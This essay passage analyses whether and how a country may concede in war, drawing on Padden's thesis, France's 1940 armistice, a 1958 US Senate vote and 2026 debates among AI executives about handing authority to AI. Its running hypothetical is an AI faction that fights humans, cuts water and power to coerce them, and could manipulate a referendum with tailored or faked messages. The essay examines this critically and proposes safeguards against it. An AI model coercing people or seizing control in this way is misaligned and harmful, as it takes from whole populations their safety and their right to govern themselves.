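A government can have good moral reasons to stop fighting and still lack the right to decide that for everyone else. The president of the country of forty million might sign away the grid on the authority of an election held before anyone expected the war. Padden (2023) argues in the thesis *On the coherence of a duty to surrender with just war theory* that states sometimes have a duty to surrender, but that the duty has to come from the people who would live with the result. Padden uses "surrender" for any agreement that ends a war by giving the enemy some economic, political or military control it didn't have before, which would include most of the concessions discussed so far.

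### Permission to keep fighting

Padden bases a state's duty to surrender on popular sovereignty and on self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own political future, rather than on the state's weakness. If weakness created the duty, a strong army could give its neighbours a duty to obey it just by arriving. People also rank their rights differently. Some would accept foreign rule to avoid risking their children's lives, while others would take the risk, and no philosopher or president is entitled to settle that ranking for them.

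This reverses the usual burden. Most people assume that a government needs special permission to surrender. Padden holds that it needs permission to continue the war, because continuing puts other people's lives at risk, and that it must seek terms if the public won't give it. (An invader has an even stronger duty to stop, though an AI faction is unlikely to be moved by that.)

Self-determination also limits what a government may sign. A government may accept changes to some laws, or give up money or territory, but it can't hand over sovereignty. The offer in the running example is probably permissible because the government stays in office, but a surrender that let the AI systems write the laws would not be.

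### What referendums and objectors are for

Padden thinks elected representatives aren't enough, because too much can change after an election. British voters re-elected Tony Blair in June 2001, before the September 11 attacks and his government's claims about Iraqi weapons, so they could hardly have been approving the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A referendum avoids this problem if the government finishes a detailed agreement before asking voters whether they can accept it.

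Padden's model is Colombia, which in 2016 held a referendum on its roughly 300-page peace agreement with the FARC rebels. Voters rejected it by 50.2% to 49.8%. The government revised the text, and Congress approved the new version without a second referendum. Colombia is an awkward model because representatives settled the matter in the end.

People who vote to stop fighting but are outvoted must be able to refuse to fight as conscientious objectors, including soldiers who change their minds after joining. Few laws give those soldiers that right. In 2005, 18 of the 29 European countries with active conscription accepted applications for objector status only before service began.

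Objectors can also undermine the vote, as one of Padden's examples shows. Forty soldiers defend a bridge in front of a village against forty attackers. One defender will leave unless the odds are very good. Another will stay only if the numbers are equal, another only if the defenders are outnumbered by no more than one, and so on. When the most cautious soldier leaves, the next one does too, and soon the bridge is empty, although 39 of the 40 would have voted to hold it. Padden concludes that an explicit vote should take priority over what people show by leaving. But if objectors may leave during a war, the same thing could happen at the cable sites, and the country would lose its leverage before it had any terms to vote on. Australia lets soldiers who object apply for a transfer to another unit. An army could move objectors from the cable sites to repairing water mains, provided enough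 others were willing to replace them.

### France in June 1940

By mid-June 1940, German troops were in Paris and the French government had fled to Bordeaux. The prime minister, Paul Reynaud, wanted the army to capitulate while the government carried on the war from North Africa. The Dutch had done something similar a month earlier. General Maxime Weygand, the commander-in-chief, refused because he thought capitulation would dishonour the army. He insisted that the government ask for an armistice instead.

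Reynaud resigned on 16 June, and President Albert Lebrun appointed Philippe Pétain, who asked for terms within hours. Under the constitutional laws of 1875, both chambers of parliament had to approve a peace treaty, and only a law could give away territory. An armistice was not a peace treaty and gave away no territory, so the cabinet could sign one by itself. Parliament never voted on the armistice. On 10 July, with the armistice already in force, parliament voted 569 to 80 to let Pétain write a new constitution.

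Charles de Gaulle had been a junior minister for less than two weeks when he flew to London on 17 June 1940. The next day he called on French soldiers to join him. He argued that a government under the enemy's power had no right to give up the country's independence. Nobody had elected him, only a few thousand people joined him that summer, and a French court-martial sentenced him to death in August. In 1944 his own government voided the laws Pétain had made since 16 June 1940. If Germany had won the war, de Gaulle would presumably have been regarded as a rebel with a small following.

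Pétain's government probably had the authority to ask for an armistice by ordinary legal standards. Padden's standard is higher, but a referendum was impossible with millions of people on the roads, and most of them seem to have wanted the fighting to stop. After Pétain announced on 17 June that he was seeking terms, soldiers acted as though it had stopped. Padden cites an estimate that Germany took about half of its 1.5 million French prisoners between that speech and the armistice. A leader who announces a concession before agreeing on its terms can therefore make the decision for everyone, regardless of any later vote.

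Padden holds that the armistice did not bind people who kept resisting. It did not guarantee their rights, and the occupation grew worse than anything they could have accepted in June 1940. The occupiers and Pétain's officials confiscated Jewish property and sent French workers to Germany. After resisters began killing German soldiers in 1941, Hitler ordered the execution of at least 50 hostages for each lethal attack. Those reprisals are the best argument against resistance, because the hostages had not chosen to take the risk. Padden accepts that the danger to hostages may make some resistance wrong, but does not accept that signing an armistice makes resistance wrong.

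A right to go on resisting has a price, which the bargaining model can show. In the earlier example, fighting was worth 0.63 of the stakes to the AI faction, so it would offer the humans at most 0.37. Suppose it thinks resistance is 50% likely to wreck the settlement and leave it with only 0.50. It then has to keep a share s for which

0.5s + 0.5 × 0.50 ≥ 0.63,

so s must be at least 0.76, and its best offer falls to 0.24. A society that reserves the right to resist should expect worse terms. It could recover some of the difference by promising to resist only after a breach, if it can control its own resisters.

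### Consent given under threat

A country that votes for terms while its hospitals have no power doesn't seem to have consented to them, just as a person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint hasn't consented to give it away. Padden mostly agrees. A farmer who gives an occupying army a tenth of the harvest has acquiesced, which is weaker than what Padden calls true consent. "Non-dissent", when people had a chance to object and didn't, is weaker still. A wartime referendum can measure only which terms people will put up with.

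A vote held under threat may be enough to give a government authority over its own citizens, even though it gives the enemy no right to what it takes. Padden insists that an aggressor gains no rightful claim to land that voters give up to end a war. But the government still has to choose whether to concede, and a vote to fight on would also be held under threat, so the vote can still authorize that choice.

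The AI systems could still abuse this by cutting off the water a week before the vote. Minimum terms that parliament had set in advance would limit what the systems could gain.

### People who would suffer most

Article 19 of the French armistice required France to hand over any German on its territory whom Germany named. Many of them were refugees from the Nazis. French police delivered Rudolf Hilferding, a former German finance minister, in 1941, and he died in custody within days. The refugees had no vote in France, and a referendum on the armistice would probably have passed without them. In the four years after the armistice, Germany deported about 75,000 Jews from France with the help of Pétain's government, and nearly all of them died.

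Padden recognises that a plebiscite doesn't protect minorities and suggests requiring two majorities, one in the whole country and one among residents of the territory the government would give up. This works for a border province but less well for people spread across the country, such as patients who depend on machines that use a lot of electricity. Giving every such group a veto could also prevent peace. If five groups each had an independent 80% chance of approving the terms, the chance that all five would approve would be only about 33%.

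A better protection is to forbid some terms even if a majority would accept them. Padden points to the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, under which people in occupied territory keep the convention's protections even if their own authorities sign an agreement that removes them. A concession rule could similarly forbid any government to hand over a named group or to accept terms that would deny it food, water or medical care. The rest of the country might then have to fight on to protect a small minority, and more people could die than the minority has members. Two million deaths would be hard to justify for the sake of a few dozen refugees. The prohibition is easier to defend when the group is large or the terms are likely to be extended to others.

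### People who can't vote yet

In a country with half a million births a year, forty million people who never voted on the terms of a concession will have lived under them within eighty years. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that one generation has no right to bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that laws should expire after that period.

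Future people can't vote on whether to concede, which is a reason to prefer terms that they could change. It isn't a reason to fight on, because refusing the terms also binds them, and does so more completely if it leads to the deaths of those who would have been their parents. Padden's rule that people must always keep some means of contesting the state's decisions also favors terms that can be changed, and seems to rule out a permanent surrender even if every living adult votes for it.

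An agreement could expire after 19 years unless a new referendum renewed it. But the AI systems would have little reason to respect the expiry date if the country had no leverage by then. The clause is worth asking for only together with a source of leverage that will last 19 years, such as the army's control of the cable sites.

### What other countries depend on

In March 1940 France and Britain promised each other not to make a separate peace. France's armistice with Germany broke that promise and endangered Britain, because Germany might take control of the French navy, one of the largest in the world. Germany promised not to use the French ships, and the French navy promised not to let it. Britain trusted neither promise, and on 3 July it attacked the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, killing nearly 1,300 sailors who had been its allies two weeks earlier. When German troops tried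 to seize the ships at Toulon in November 1942, French crews sank them as the navy had promised, though Britain could not have known in 1940 that they would.

A country that concedes to an AI faction could endanger its neighbours in the same way. Suppose that accepting the offer saves two million lives at home, but the extra electricity makes the faction 10 percentage points more likely to win a war elsewhere, where defeat would mean 30 million more deaths. The expected loss abroad is three million lives, which voters in a national referendum could ignore when they weigh the lives saved at home. Padden's principle is to ask the people whose rights would be reduced. Taken literally, that includes the neighbours, but they would have every reason to vote against conceding, because another country would have to go on fighting.

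It seems fairer to give allies a say in what the country hands over than in whether it stops fighting. The government could be free to end its own war but obliged to disable the most dangerous equipment rather than transfer it, as French crews did when they scuttled their fleet at Toulon in 1942. The faction would offer less in return for such a concession.

### A vote that the enemy can influence

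Colombia's referendum failed by fewer than 54,000 votes out of about 13 million, so about 27,000 people changing their minds would have reversed the result. An AI faction that could write a different message to every voter might persuade that many without much difficulty. Paper ballots would protect the count, but they would not stop the faction from influencing what voters believe.

A faction can legitimately influence voters by improving its offer or proving that it has kept an earlier promise, since both give them good reasons to accept. Forging casualty figures or faking messages from relatives in the north is illegitimate. A vote that the stronger side organises is also worth very little, and Padden mentions the 2014 referendum with which Vladimir Putin tried to justify taking Crimea.

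Allowing a government to continue a war only with the public's approval creates a further weakness. The AI systems could try to prevent the vote, for example by cutting power on polling day, and then argue that the government had no permission to fight. In exceptional circumstances, Padden allows other ways of finding out what people want. A rule should specify these in advance, perhaps a vote of local councils, and postpone the duty to seek terms if the referendum is attacked.

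### What a vote in peacetime would settle

By Padden's standard, people truly consent to being governed by another state only if they vote for it in complete peace, with no threats and no sense that war is likely. Holding a vote on a concession rule before any war would come much closer to this standard than holding one during a war. It still wouldn't quite qualify, since a country that adopts such a rule presumably thinks it might need it.

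A peacetime vote would help most with the claims of other countries, because there would be time to negotiate a treaty on what no country may hand over. It would also make manipulation harder, because journalists could still travel and check what people were being told. It would do less for minorities. Few voters would know whether they would live in the occupied half of the country, which should make them more careful about its interests, but they would already know whether they depended on dialysis and were therefore at risk from a power cut. The vote would help future generations only if the rule came up for renewal, say every ten years, so that new adults could vote on it.

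Padden's objection to representatives also applies to a peacetime vote. Voters would know no more about the eventual terms than British voters in 2001 knew about Iraq. A peacetime vote can reasonably settle the procedure, the minimum terms and which groups to protect, but it can't replace a decision on the actual offer. This is another reason to prefer a trigger that forces a vote over one that forces a concession.

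### The Senate vote of August 1958

The United States has made it harder for its government even to prepare for such a decision. In the summer of 1958, Phillips, the retired general, wrote in a newspaper that three research agencies working for the Defense Department were studying whether the country could keep fighting after a nuclear attack, and that one was examining when surrender would be advisable. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat, had the article printed in the *Congressional Record* as evidence that President Eisenhower was neglecting the country's defences. Senator Richard Russell cared more about the word "surrender" and proposed banning public money for any study of when to surrender.

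American Diplomacy recounts the debate. Russell said he knew of no war won by a nation that had entered it with a plan to surrender. He argued that if the government was thinking of surrender, it might as well surrender at once and save the billions it was spending on defence. He also wanted to reassure the public and warn foreign governments. Senator Styles Bridges called such studies a Communist technique for softening the country up and wanted the officials responsible dismissed.

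The opponents mostly argued that the ban was unnecessary. William Knowland, the Republican leader, said that no study of an American surrender existed. John Sherman Cooper thought the ban showed a lack of faith in the country's institutions, and asked whether it would cover a surrender like the Corregidor garrison's in 1942. Richard Neuberger asked whether the Senate would also ban spending on green paint if a newspaper reported that the president planned to paint the White House green.

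Phillips made a better argument in a letter after the vote. One of the agencies had estimated that a nuclear attack could kill 15 million to 90 million Americans. He thought nobody could honestly reach such figures without asking whether to stop fighting while the loser still had something to trade, in Kecskemeti's terms. But Phillips did not advocate surrender, and had written the article to argue for stronger defences.

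He also maintained that the surrender study was real, and that many senators had mistaken Kecskemeti's book for it. American Diplomacy sides with Knowland. Phillips seems more likely to be right, because he quotes a senator's account that the defence secretary told the president "the studies were only theoretical", which would be an odd way to describe studies that didn't exist.

The Senate passed the ban by 88 votes to 2. Several senators who voted for it said they wished nobody had proposed it, and two others had pointed out that a vote against it would look like a willingness to surrender. This is a discouraging precedent for a wartime vote in parliament, where members would face the same pressure with far more at stake. However, the senators knew that supporting the ban would kill no one, and more of them might have opposed it if lives had depended on the vote. A secret ballot would reduce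 the pressure, but voters would not know which members had chosen to continue the war.

The law is still in force. It keeps officials from planning for a surrender, so a president might have to decide on one with no preparation. It doesn't forbid surrender itself or stop a university from studying it with private money.

### Handing over power without a war

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should voluntarily hand decisions to superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, described a view that had become common among some Anthropic employees, that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep it. The usual argument starts from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that they are safer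 than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less, and it could make sense to hand over decisions in medicine or disaster prevention for the same reason.

Mills linked this view to past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical" cases to AI, but that in many other cases they would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

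Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called giving governance to AI "a terrible idea." He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as designing a cancer drug, about which he had mixed views. He thought some uses might need limits, including AI that builds the next AI too autonomously. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him about the slogans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

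The executives may disagree less than this suggests. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control. All of these companies sell systems that take over more human work each year, so in practice they disagree about where to stop.

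People can refuse or end a voluntary delegation without being attacked for it. For example, a hospital that lets an AI system choose drug doses can give that job back to its doctors. A concession is different because a country that refuses an AI faction's terms can expect the war to continue. Delegation can also benefit everyone involved, whereas a country that concedes under force is only limiting its losses.

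The line is less clear when people accept something because they think they can't prevent it. Dean Ball of OpenAI told a Harvard audience that much of the AI industry expects machines to take control of governments and companies, and he explained that people expect this because they find it inevitable, not because they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who did not want AI to rule but thought it "much better" than everyone dying. He was reasoning like a citizen of a country losing a war, although no one had threatened him. In Padden's terms this is acquiescence at most, and for the billions of people who haven't been asked, it is not even non-dissent. Neither a company nor its staff has the authority to accept such an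 outcome for them.

Delegation can also become hard to reverse even when no one makes a threat. If the hospital's doctors forget how to set doses, taking the decision back will kill patients. A country might freely let AI systems run its grid for twenty years and train no engineers to run it by hand. If those systems later joined an AI faction, the country would have much less to bargain with.
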